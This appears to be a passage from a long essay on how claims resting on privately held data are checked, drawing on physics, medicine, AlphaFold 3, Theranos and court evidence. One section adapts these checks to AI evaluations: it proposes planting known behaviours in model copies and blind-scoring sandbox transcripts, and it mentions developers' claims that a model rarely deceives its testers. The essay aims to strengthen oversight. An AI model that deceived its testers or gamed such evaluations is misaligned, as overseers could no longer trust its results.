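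The team also checks that its method can find something already known. When physicists look for Higgs bosons that decay into four electrons or muons, the same search should also find Z bosons, whose mass they know precisely. If the Z bosons were missing or had the wrong mass, the detector or the analysis would be at fault. Without this check, a team that found no new particle couldn't tell whether the particle was absent or the method had missed it. Teams also run the opposite test, on collisions where they expect little or no signal.

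Blind analysis means fixing every step of an analysis before seeing the result. A 1981 case from Stanford, where a group was looking for free quarks, shows why physicists want it. Free quarks would carry one or two thirds of an electron's charge. The group levitated small niobium balls, measured their charge, and got a fractional value in 14 of 39 measurements. But the physicists could see the charge while deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to the charge and that the group subtract it only after making all its decisions. The group published no further results from the experiment.

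Particle physicists now use a similar trick for precision measurements, in which software adds a hidden offset to the result. If a particle's mass comes out at 125.1 units and the offset is 2.6, the team sees 127.7. The team can still check whether two halves of its data agree, because both carry the same offset, but it can't see whether its result matches an earlier measurement, so a match can't lead it to stop looking for mistakes.

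Instead of using the offset, teams testing whether a signal exists develop the analysis on simulated collisions and on real collisions that should not contain the signal. They look at the remaining data only after settling every step, and they have to agree in advance to accept whatever they find. Preregistration serves a similar purpose in other fields. The procedure relies on good faith, since the physicists have the data and could look early.

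To count as a discovery, a result has to reach five sigma, or five standard deviations from what physicists would expect without the new effect. The probability that chance alone would produce such a result is below 2.87 in 10 million. Physicists set the threshold this high partly because they look in many places. Chance produces a three-sigma result about once in 740 tries, so a collaboration that checks 1,000 independent masses for new particles should expect one or two by luck. The probability of even one five-sigma result in those 1,000 tries is about 1 in 3,500. Physicists have also seen many three- and four-sigma effects disappear when they collected more data. But the threshold protects only against chance. Junk and Lyons point out that a systematic error nobody has allowed for can produce a false discovery at any level of significance.

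Colleagues then review the result. Junk and Lyons describe how this worked at CDF, a detector at an earlier American collider. A team presented its analysis to a working group, answered the group's questions, which sometimes took substantial new work, and presented it again. A committee that had not worked on the result reviewed the draft paper, and the whole collaboration then had two chances to comment. Anyone who remained unconvinced could take their name off the paper. Large collaborations also have separate groups that calibrate the detector for everyone, which makes it harder for a team to adjust the calibration towards the result it wants. Junk and Lyons concede that a collaboration can still convince itself of a wrong result, so they value outside referees, who often come from rival collaborations.

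Outsiders can also check part of the analysis. ATLAS has begun to publish likelihood functions, which give the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the quantity being measured. Outsiders can use them to redo the statistics or test a theory ATLAS had not considered, but they have to accept all the earlier steps that turned detector signals into those functions. Even the full data would be incomplete, because each of the two detectors can record only up to 1,000 of the roughly one billion collisions that take place inside it every second, and the rest are lost.

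### LIGO's fake signal

Finding a known particle tests the detector and the software, but not how physicists behave when they think they have made a historic discovery. LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, tried to test that too. During a run that ended in 2010, LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data. The analysts knew this might happen but not whether or when it would, and the answer was kept in an envelope.

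On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal. It was fake, but the scientists didn't know that until they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, they had telescopes search the sky for an afterglow, looked for faults in the equipment, and calculated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They then wrote a paper reporting evidence for the first direct detection of gravitational waves. A separate committee checked the work and voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce.

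The scientists had recovered the signal well, but their analysis had pointed to two merging black holes, while the fake represented a neutron star merging with a black hole. The location in the sky was also wrong. Within hours, they traced both problems to the software that had created the fake, which used an outdated model of the waves and contained a sign error.

Because the signal could be fake, both hopeful and sceptical researchers had reason to question their first reaction. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the choice between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and dismissing the event to get some sleep.

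The exercise showed that the team could find a realistic signal, but not that they would reject a realistic malfunction, because nobody had planted one. It also introduced a new possible error, so when LIGO detected its first real wave in 2015, staff had to establish that nobody had injected it. Anyone can now download the 2010 data, including the fake signal, from GWOSC's *blind_injection* page and try their own methods on it.

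### Several analyses of the same data

LIGO could compare detectors thousands of kilometres apart, but the Event Horizon Telescope had only one array. In April 2017, its collaboration combined eight radio telescopes in six places into a virtual telescope about as wide as the Earth. In 2019 the collaboration published the first image of the region around a black hole, at the centre of the galaxy M87. No other array had the resolution to check the image.

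The telescopes captured only part of the information needed for a picture, so the collaboration had to make assumptions about the rest. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, describe how it tried to keep those assumptions from determining the result. Four teams, forbidden to communicate, each made an image from the same early data. Two mainly used CLEAN, a standard method that builds up an image from bright points. The other two mainly used methods that search for an image that fits the data and has certain features, such as smoothness. All four teams got a ring of about the same size, brighter in the south. They disagreed about its thickness, among other things, and the collaboration trusted only the features they agreed on.

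The collaboration then tested three software pipelines on artificial data. It took four simple shapes (a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs), calculated what the telescopes would have recorded for each, and checked whether the software could recover the shape. For one pipeline, it tried 37,500 combinations of settings and kept the 1,572 that worked well enough. Different shapes produced different images, which shows that the software was not drawing a ring every time. Finally, the collaboration ran the three pipelines on the real data, blurred the images to the same resolution and averaged them, which lost some detail but kept the features the images had in common.

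Doboszewski and Elder argue that agreement between such different methods is a good reason to believe in the ring. Weinstein, a critic they discuss, objects that at most one method can be correct, and that a fourth might show no shadow. They reply that the methods are tools for making images, not rival descriptions of the black hole, so more than one can work. The tests on known shapes support this reply. These checks cover only the analysis, though, and if the telescopes had recorded something wrongly, every method would have started from the same error.

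Comparing the pipelines could not reveal such an error. Suppose pipeline 1 gives the ring's diameter as x₁ = t + d + a₁, where t is the true diameter, d is an error in the shared data and a₁ is an error introduced by the pipeline itself. Pipeline 2 gives x₂ = t + d + a₂. The difference between the two results is a₁ − a₂, because d cancels out, so the pipelines will agree just as well if d is large as if it is zero. Averaging the results does not remove d either, for the same reason that 10,000 runs could not correct a faulty grading program.

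Finding errors in the data requires different data. The Event Horizon Telescope had observations from four days and in two frequency bands, which two centres processed separately. The collaboration checked whether the ring remained when it left out individual telescopes. These comparisons could reveal some errors, but not a fault that affected the whole array every day. Doboszewski and Elder accept that the Large Hadron Collider arguably has a stronger case, because its two detectors collect separate evidence.

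They also describe a case where different data did expose a mistake. The team behind BICEP2, a telescope that studied the oldest light in the universe, claimed to have found traces of gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. The team had used a poor model of the dust in our galaxy, and dust could explain the entire signal. Testing a wider range of dust models might have shown that the claim was fragile, but showing that the model was wrong required data from another instrument, Planck.

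### Testing error bars from published graphs

People who cannot use the Large Hadron Collider can still test whether its physicists judge their own uncertainty well. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (Sahin and Özcan, 2026) did this with 373 graphs from 55 papers that ATLAS and CMS published between 2020 and 2025.

Each graph comes from a search for a new particle or effect. It shows a limit, the highest rate at which collisions could be producing the particle without the team noticing. It also shows the limit the team would expect if the particle didn't exist, with two uncertainty bands around it. Readers take the bands to contain the actual limit 68.3% and 95.4% of the time. If actual limits fall outside the bands more often than that implies, the physicists are too confident, and if they fall outside less often, the bands may be too wide.

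| | Inner band (meant to hold 68.3%) | Outer band (meant to hold 95.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | 66.1% ± 4.4 | 95.3% ± 1.9 |
| ATLAS | 73.3% ± 7.6 | 99.2% ± 0.4 |

The ± figures are standard errors in percentage points. Sahin and Özcan estimated them by resampling whole papers, because graphs in the same paper share data and methods. Both CMS figures match their targets. The ATLAS figure for the inner band is also within one standard error of its target, but the figure for the outer band is clearly too high. About one limit in 22 should have fallen outside that band, but fewer than one in 100 did.

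There are several possible explanations. ATLAS may estimate its uncertainties cautiously, which would widen the bands. Some searches expect very few relevant collisions, and then the usual percentages no longer apply. Or the team may have calculated the "expected" limit after fitting its model to the real data, in which case the bands partly follow the result. Small numbers would mostly prevent limits from falling below the bands, but hardly any ATLAS limits fell beyond either edge of the outer band. Sahin and Özcan therefore think the bands are too wide and that small numbers add to the effect. They could not determine why the bands are too wide, partly because they found no paper whose authors said whether they had calculated the expected limit before or after the fit.

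Özcan is a member of ATLAS and a co-author of the ATLAS papers in the sample, so the researchers were not complete outsiders. But they worked from public graphs and have released their code, so anyone can repeat the study without asking ATLAS or CMS. The results are reassuring about overconfidence, which is the more worrying fault. They are less informative about systematic error, because the study would not detect a mistake that moved the expected and actual limits together.

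### Results that did not hold up

In September 2011, a collaboration called OPERA reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to its detector in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The effect was about six sigma, above the threshold for a discovery. OPERA repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result, but it used the same timing equipment. Boyd recounts in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that the collaboration revised its interpretation after finding a disconnected cable.

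The two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider have also produced the same false signal. In 2015, data from both showed signs of a particle that decayed into two photons and had a mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs boson. Neither result reached five sigma and neither collaboration claimed a discovery, but physicists wrote about 500 papers on the supposed particle. About six months later, the collaborations analysed more data and the signal disappeared.

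Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, uses this case to argue that Junk and Lyons are too pleased with their field. Every year, anomalies that attract great interest and then vanish waste time and damage credibility, even if nobody formally announces a discovery. Fowlie partly blames physicists' habit of treating p as a measure of evidence. Under mild assumptions, when p = 0.05 the probability that there is no effect is still at least about 30%. This is a fair criticism of how physicists reacted, but the five-sigma rule prevented a false claim of discovery, and more data from the same collider quickly settled the question.

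Agreement between experiments has misled physicists on a larger scale. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence for a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, and six more did so within a few years. Larger studies then found no evidence of it, and physicists concluded that this particular pentaquark does not exist. Junk and Lyons list the lack of blind analysis among the possible causes of the mistaken reports.

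A dispute about dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, has lasted much longer. DAMA/LIBRA, an underground experiment in Italy, used sodium iodide crystals that give off light when a particle hits them. As the Earth moves around the Sun, it should meet slightly more dark matter in June than in December. DAMA/LIBRA and its predecessor have reported such a yearly cycle since 1997. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) gives its significance as 13.7 sigma. The cycle is certainly in the data, but physicists dispute whether dark matter causes it.

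Much more sensitive detectors made of other materials have found no dark matter. This alone did not refute DAMA/LIBRA, because dark matter might interact differently with sodium or iodine than with other materials such as xenon. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, tried a broad range of theories and could not reconcile the signal with the other experiments, but a theory they did not try might. Two teams therefore built detectors from the same kind of crystal as DAMA/LIBRA's, ANAIS-112 in Spain and COSINE-100 in South Korea. Dark matter should produce the same cycle in both places.

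DAMA/LIBRA's annual cycle did not appear in the two new detectors. DAMA/LIBRA's count varies by about 10.5 events a day either side of its average, per tonne of crystal and per unit of energy. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) combined about six years of data from each new detector and found a variation of 0.5 ± 1.9, which is consistent with no cycle. This rules out DAMA/LIBRA's figure at 4.7 sigma, or at 3.5 sigma in a narrower energy range. ANAIS-112 ran until January 2026, by which time it had reached a sensitivity of about five sigma.

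*Towards a Robust Model-Independent Test of the DAMA/LIBRA Dark Matter Signal* (2025) notes that one company made the crystals for both replications, and that DAMA/LIBRA used a different supplier. Crystals may differ in how much light they give off when a particle hits a nucleus, so identical hits could register at different energies. The ANAIS-112 team measured the light from its own crystals, adjusted for the difference, and still excluded the signal at 4.2 sigma, according to Martinez and colleagues. The crystals are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, but nobody has yet established what causes the cycle.

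DAMA/LIBRA is more like a closed model than the collider is. Boyd writes that other physicists seem to suspect the collaboration of being opaque and proprietary. They could not settle the matter with DAMA/LIBRA's own detector, so they had to obtain very pure crystals, build new detectors and wait years for data. The combined result came 28 years after the first claim. This check was possible only because dark matter, if it exists, passes through the new detectors in Spain and South Korea as well as the original one in Italy.

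### What an AI developer could copy

Most of these safeguards would work for a closed model, and a developer could use them without giving anyone else access.

| Safeguard | What a developer could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sensitivity | State before a test how small a difference it could detect | Unrealistic test scenarios |
| Known signals | Train a known behaviour into a copy of the model and see whether the test finds it | Behaviours unlike the planted one |
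| Secret fake signals | Have a few employees plant such a copy without telling the analysts | False alarms, unless they plant some of those too |
| Blind analysis | Hide which model gave which answer until the scoring rules are final | Errors in the scoring rules |
| A threshold set in advance | Say beforehand what result would support the claim | Systematic error |
| Several pipelines | Ask separate teams to analyse the same transcripts | Errors in how the company produced the transcripts |
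| Internal review | Let employees outside the project demand changes or remove their names | Mistakes and interests that the whole company shares |
| Published likelihoods | Publish the result of every test scenario | Errors made before scoring |

In a sandbox test like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, the people who write the scoring rules would not need to know which model produced which transcript. If the announcement also gave the test's sensitivity, readers could tell whether a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two models was large enough for the test to detect.

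The five-sigma threshold would need changing for research on AI models. Junk and Lyons observe that facts about particles don't change while physicists wait for more data, whereas a delay in a drug trial can lead to deaths. A developer with three-sigma evidence that its model is dangerous should warn people without waiting for five-sigma evidence. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence for a claim that a model is safe.

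Developers could also make a study like Sahin and Özcan's possible by publishing a predicted range before each evaluation. Outsiders could then count how often the results fell within those ranges, which would require a few dozen evaluations but no access to the models. This would test how well a developer estimates its own uncertainty, though a developer could still choose which evaluations to publish.

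### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists have strong motives to find something, such as the chance of a Nobel Prize. But they can publish a null result, and experimenters almost never test theories they invented themselves. A closed model is a product, and the company that tests it also built it and may earn more if the results are favourable. The company's internal reviewers all have the same employer, while the reviewers in a physics collaboration come from many institutions.

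Physicists also study something that stays the same when their equipment changes. They can check each detector upgrade against the Z boson, and they could resolve the 750 GeV question by collecting more collisions. AI developers change and retire the models being studied, so outsiders often cannot collect more data on the version a finding was about.

CMS shares the collider with ATLAS, and it can run its own search and publish a conflicting result without ATLAS's consent. No rival team has that kind of access to a closed model. The developer may invite a second team to test the model, but it chooses the team and sets the terms.

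The comparison works best when researchers use a model as an instrument to find something outside it, such as a proof. Others can check the proof with their own tools, just as they can observe a distant galaxy with their own telescopes. But many of the findings that outsiders most want to check are about the model itself. A claim about what happens inside one closed model is true or false of that model alone, so outsiders cannot check it with another instrument. Experiments on open-weight models can test whether language models in general work that way, but not whether the developer was right about its own model.

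AI models are easier to duplicate than large physics experiments. Doboszewski and Elder explain that such experiments are often unique because a second one would cost too much, need a rare site or require more trained people than the field has. A model's weights are a computer file, so a developer could give a rival team an exact copy. The team would need expensive computers to run it, and the developer may have good commercial or security reasons to refuse. But physicists accept having only one collider because building a second is impractical, and that excuse is much weaker for a developer that could allow the check and decides not to.

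## How research on data held by one company has been judged

Readers have reason to worry when the company that runs a study also profits from the result. Medicine has the best figures on how much this matters, because companies fund many drug and device trials, while governments and charities fund similar ones.

### Sponsorship bias in medicine

The 2017 update of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independent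 studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

Lundh and colleagues then looked for the cause in common trial flaws, comparing how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, whether they had lost track of patients, and whether they had left out outcomes they measured. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these biases.

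Some of the bias probably enters before a trial begins. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of the evidence on vacuum dressings, lists unsuitable comparisons among the faults that critics associate with sponsorship. A company that tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's can make its own look better without falsifying anything, and anyone who repeats the trial exactly will get the same result. Companies may also mostly pay for trials they expect to succeed, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the gap. The 1.27 therefore doesn't measure how many sponsored findings are false, and turning it into a discount takes further assumptions, which a later section sets out.

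More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials may be unusually favourable, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage. Most of the trials had made a full protocol available, and these favoured the sponsor at least as often as the rest. Only five trials had data classed as available to others.

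Doctors still rely on company trials, partly because drug regulators can check the data themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration can obtain the records of individual patients, rerun the company's analysis, and send inspectors to compare the data with the files at the hospitals that ran the trial. A company that refuses can't sell the drug. These powers make it much riskier for a company to invent patients or hide results, even in trials that no inspector visits. They do less to stop a company from choosing a comparison that flatters its drug, which may be why sponsorship bias persists despite close regulation.

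Reviewers without those powers depend on what companies give them. One manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials of the vacuum dressings, and the reviewers could not get all the unpublished results.

### Surgisphere's hospital records

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, to a higher risk of death in COVID-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. Live Science reported that Surgisphere described its database as a collection of anonymised health records from hospitals that used its software. The World Health Organization paused a trial of hydroxychloroquine after the study came out.

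Other scientists soon questioned the data. With Desai's consent, his three co-authors commissioned independent reviewers to find out where the records had come from, as they describe in their retraction notice, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*. Surgisphere would not send the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit. It cited confidentiality, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

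The three co-authors retracted the paper on 4 June, writing that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020). *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper based on Surgisphere's data, about heart disease and blood-pressure drugs. That paper's authors had not been given the raw data either, Mathias (2020) notes in *Lancet, NEJM retract COVID-19 treatment studies*.

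The authors withdrew their papers because nobody could confirm the data. That was reason enough, but it did not establish what was in the database. Hardwig was right that scientists have to trust their colleagues, but the 99 physicists in his example each did part of the work. Here, three authors trusted the fourth for all of the data, and the journals' reviewers and editors trusted all four. The auditors depended on Desai's consent, so they could do nothing when the company refused to share the data.

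Other researchers could have tested the claim about the drugs by running a trial, without access to Surgisphere's records. But the study had made such trials harder to run. MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok, called the retracted papers extremely damaging to trials of the two drugs around the world. The WHO had announced on 3 June that its trial would resume.

### A materials study at an unnamed company

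In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an unnamed American company. Unlike readers of the Surgisphere papers, its readers did not know whose data it used. The company was said to employ more than 1,000 researchers, and those who used an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials (summarised in The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*). Two leading MIT economists praised the work. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

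Those two economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, later came to doubt the paper and told MIT, which began an internal review in early February 2025. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the site hosting the paper to withdraw it. The site removed the paper, citing the validity of the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

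The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place. MIT could question its own student, and doing so ended the paper's influence after about six months. But the university said that privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, so outsiders had to trust that the withdrawal was justified, as they had earlier trusted the finding.

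It is reasonable to trust the withdrawal more, because MIT was disowning work that had brought it favourable attention and the two economists were withdrawing support for a paper they had publicly praised. People who report something against their own interest are less likely to have distorted it, although they can still be wrong.

### Amgen's 53 cancer papers

Over about ten years, scientists at Amgen, an American biotechnology company, tried to confirm published cancer research before building drug projects on it. In 2012, Amgen's former head of cancer research, C. Glenn Begley, and Lee Ellis reported in *Nature* that the company had confirmed the findings of only 6 out of 53 "landmark" papers (11%), an unwelcome result for Amgen.

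The scientists had made a serious effort to reproduce the findings. When they failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. But they had deliberately chosen papers that reported something completely new, which are more likely to be wrong than ordinary ones. They also tested the findings in additional experimental models, because a drug has to work in more than one narrow set-up. Some of the 47 findings they could not reproduce may therefore have been true, but only under limited conditions.

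Begley and Ellis did not name the papers, so nobody could tell how many failures were of that kind. They withheld the names partly because some of the original authors had made Amgen's scientists sign agreements not to disclose conflicting data. Begley told Reuters, in an article carried by Fox News, that "the world will never know" which studies failed. According to the article, Amgen repeated one paper's experiment 50 times without getting the result. The paper's lead scientist said the original team had done the experiment six times, got the result once, and published it because it made the best story. If that is accurate, other researchers may still be relying on the paper without knowing about the five failures.

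Nobody could therefore reproduce the influential finding that other people's work could not be reproduced. The drug company Bayer had published a similar report in 2011, also without naming the studies. Its scientists could reproduce the published findings in fewer than a quarter of its 47 cancer projects, even with three or four of them working full time for up to a year. Bayer presumably believed its own results, since it dropped projects it had paid for, but its scientists could have made the same technical mistakes as anyone else.

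Independent scientists could still test the general claim that much early cancer research does not replicate. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, part of a public replication project, treats the Bayer and Amgen figures as worrying first evidence. Fewer than half of the project's replications succeeded. This result supports the general claim much better than it supports Amgen's figure of 11%, because the project tested different papers by different standards.

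Kane and Kimmelman, writing about that project, ask how often failed replications stop treatments that would have worked. Outsiders can't use the Amgen report to answer that question because they don't know which treatments to follow up. According to BioSpace's *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies*, Amgen did later publish its data on three failed replications of named studies, and a company scientist explained that publishing through ordinary peer review took too much time and effort.

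### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

AlphaFold 3, an AI model from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper on it in May 2024 without the code. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack, a peer reviewer, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it. Dunbrack and others protested in an open letter, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN.

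Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 through a website, but at first for only ten predictions a day. The site also did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, replied that the journal sometimes makes exceptions to its policy on sharing code, for reasons that include biosecurity. The reviewers had received pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that a computer cannot run. According to the letter, turning that into working software would take months.

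DeepMind soon promised to release the program and did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that the terms ruled out commercial use, and that anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only academics could apply, according to a *Nature* news story quoted by Human Progress.

By early 2025 several rival teams, including the makers of Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, had built models from AlphaFold 3's published design without waiting for its code. The Chai-1 team reported success on 77% of a standard set of protein and drug-like molecule pairs, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?*

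The rebuilds fared less well in independent tests. On FoldBench, a benchmark that left out test cases closely resembling the models' training data, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 64.9% of protein and small-molecule pairs, nearly 10% ahead of Boltz-1, which came second. It also led on antibodies binding to their targets, though *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* gives its success rate there as only 47.9%. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on immune-system proteins, with the same number of attempts for each, and AlphaFold 3 generally beat the other two.

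DeepMind's claims about ordinary proteins also held up. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's own tests had suggested that AlphaFold 3 would be slightly better than its predecessor on proteins. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found that the new model was slightly better on protein complexes, but lost this advantage when the older model made a very large number of attempts.

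Outsiders also found weaknesses that the headline scores did not show. One group altered proteins so that certain molecules should no longer bind to them, but AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecules in their usual positions. This suggests that the model had partly learned where molecules normally go without learning the physics that puts them there. Another group tested AlphaFold 3 and three rebuilds on 2,600 structures and found that accuracy fell as the structures became less like the training data, according to a summary on PREreview. Testing the rebuilds showed that this weakness was not unique to DeepMind's version.

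By 2026, open models had overtaken AlphaFold 3 on some tasks. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports a score of 70.0% on FoldBench's antibody cases. The company Tamarind Bio had been sceptical because many earlier models had done worse in independent tests than their makers claimed. Its own tests, reported in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, supported OpenDDE and two other open models. Tamarind has a commercial interest in these tools, but anyone who doubts its results can download OpenDDE and run it.

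Nobody outside Isomorphic Labs can test IsoDDE, the more powerful successor to AlphaFold 3 that the company announced in February 2026. Scientific American reported that Isomorphic published 27 pages about IsoDDE's performance but little about how to achieve it. The OpenDDE team says its own model reaches IsoDDE's level of accuracy, though it acknowledges a remaining gap on antibodies. The team can only compare OpenDDE with the scores Isomorphic published, so if those scores are too high, OpenDDE may already be more accurate than IsoDDE.

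AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to check for a company product, because laboratories work out protein structures by experiment and put them in a public database, so anyone can compare them with the model's predictions. No such database exists for what goes on inside a closed language model. The rebuilds showed that the published design works, but outsiders had to test DeepMind's own model to check that the company had reported its scores correctly.

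### Theranos and stealth research

The blood-testing company Theranos published almost nothing that outsiders could check. It claimed to run more than 200 tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and from 2013 it offered tests through the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Running that many tests on so little blood was still unrealistic in 2018, according to *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact*.

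Early in 2015, while Theranos was still widely admired, Ioannidis (2015) pointed out in *Stealth research* that newspapers and business magazines had covered the company's technology but peer-reviewed medical journals had not. A search of the medical literature found only two papers by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects. Ioannidis warned that such stealth research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" (quoted in BioSpace, *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*). The Stanford Daily later reported that Theranos's lawyers had tried to persuade him to withdraw or soften the criticism.

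Ioannidis argued that readers could not tell whether the technology was a brilliant invention or an aggressive sales pitch, but did not claim to know that the tests failed. Journalists and regulators later found serious problems at Theranos, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. By then, patients had used the tests for years. Patients usually can't tell when a single blood result is wrong, so use alone was a slow and dangerous way to check the technology.

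Theranos was an extreme case, but publishing little was common among health start-ups. Stanford researchers later examined 47 that had been valued at more than $1 billion and found that 22 had no highly cited medical papers, according to Healthcare Dive. A company with few highly cited papers may still have a product that works. Start-ups have little reason to publish, because research has found that publishing does not affect their valuation, as *Voice is the New Blood* notes.

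### What separated the sound research from the unsound

| Research | Could anyone compel disclosure? | Did use or public evidence test the claim? | Could rivals repeat or rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company drug trials | Yes, the regulator | Yes, after approval | Yes, with their own trials |
| Surgisphere | No | Other trials could, but the paper disrupted them | Not the database |
| The materials paper | MIT could question the author, but readers could not | No | No, because nobody knew the company |
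| Amgen's report | No | Public replications tested the general claim | Not the 53 attempts |
| AlphaFold 3 | *Nature* could have refused to publish | Yes, against known structures | Yes, nearly as well at first |
| Theranos | Regulators could, but acted late | Yes, at patients' expense | No |

DeepMind's main claims held up and Surgisphere's did not, though DeepMind had just as much to gain from a favourable result. The difference was that DeepMind made predictions that could be publicly proved wrong and described its method well enough for rivals to build on it.

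The power to compel disclosure matters most when outsiders cannot test a claim themselves. Customers will find out whether a model writes good computer code, because bad code breaks, but they have no way to check a developer's claim that an unreleased model rarely tries to deceive its testers, much as outsiders could not check claims about Surgisphere's records. The developer's claim may well be true, but outsiders need someone with the authority to examine the evidence.

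### Whether a good reason for secrecy changes the evidence

Companies often have defensible reasons for secrecy. DeepMind said at first that offering AlphaFold 3 only through a website balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using the model to develop drugs. If companies had to give away everything they described in a journal, some would stop publishing. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article preferred a paper without code to no paper at all. Safety can also be a good reason, because a model that helps design medicines might also help design a toxin.

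However, a stated reason may not be the real one. Skipper mentioned biosecurity, but DeepMind had never explicitly given that as its reason for withholding the code, according to an essay published by ASBMB, an American society of biochemists. iSchools, an association of university departments, worried that less open companies might use the same exception to keep essential information from reviewers.

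A genuine reason for withholding data changes what readers should infer from a company's refusal to share it. Imagine 200 companies, 100 with sound data and 100 without. If the law forbids all of them to share their data, they will all refuse, and readers can't tell from a refusal whether a company's data are sound. If nothing prevents disclosure, perhaps 20 of the companies with sound data and 90 of the others will refuse, so 90 of the 110 refusals, or 82%, will come from companies with unsound data.

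A good reason for secrecy removes a ground for suspicion, but it is not evidence that the claim is true. Readers should still expect half the companies to have unsound data. Suppose auditors could examine the files, and that 95 of the sound companies and 10 of the unsound ones would pass. Then 95 of the 105 companies that passed, or about 90%, would have sound data. Readers cannot gain this confidence if the files stay secret, even if the company has an excellent reason for secrecy.

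This is a judgement about what readers know, not about a company's character, though it can seem unfair to one that is honest but bound by a contract or worried about misuse. Nobody blamed patients for wanting their records kept private, but that did not make Surgisphere's findings more reliable.

Most good reasons for secrecy also justify withholding information from only some people. A drug company can hide its manufacturing process from competitors while opening its trial records to a regulator. DeepMind could have let Dunbrack run the code under a confidentiality agreement, and Surgisphere could have asked a few hospitals to confirm to the auditors that they had supplied records. Meta gave university researchers access to its data for a study of the 2020 American election, though that arrangement had its own problems, discussed in a later section. A company that refuses every such arrangement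 needs a reason to exclude even one trustworthy checker, and the risk of publishing everything does not justify that.

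## How courts treat evidence the other side cannot inspect

Courts often hear from a party that relies on a test but won't show how it works. Judges can order that party to explain, which readers of a company's paper cannot do. In the United States, written rules describe what judges expect to see.

### Admission, weight and proof

A judge first decides whether to admit a piece of evidence, which means letting the jury hear it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. A judge who excludes a test result has not found that the result is false, and a jury can ignore a result that the judge admitted.

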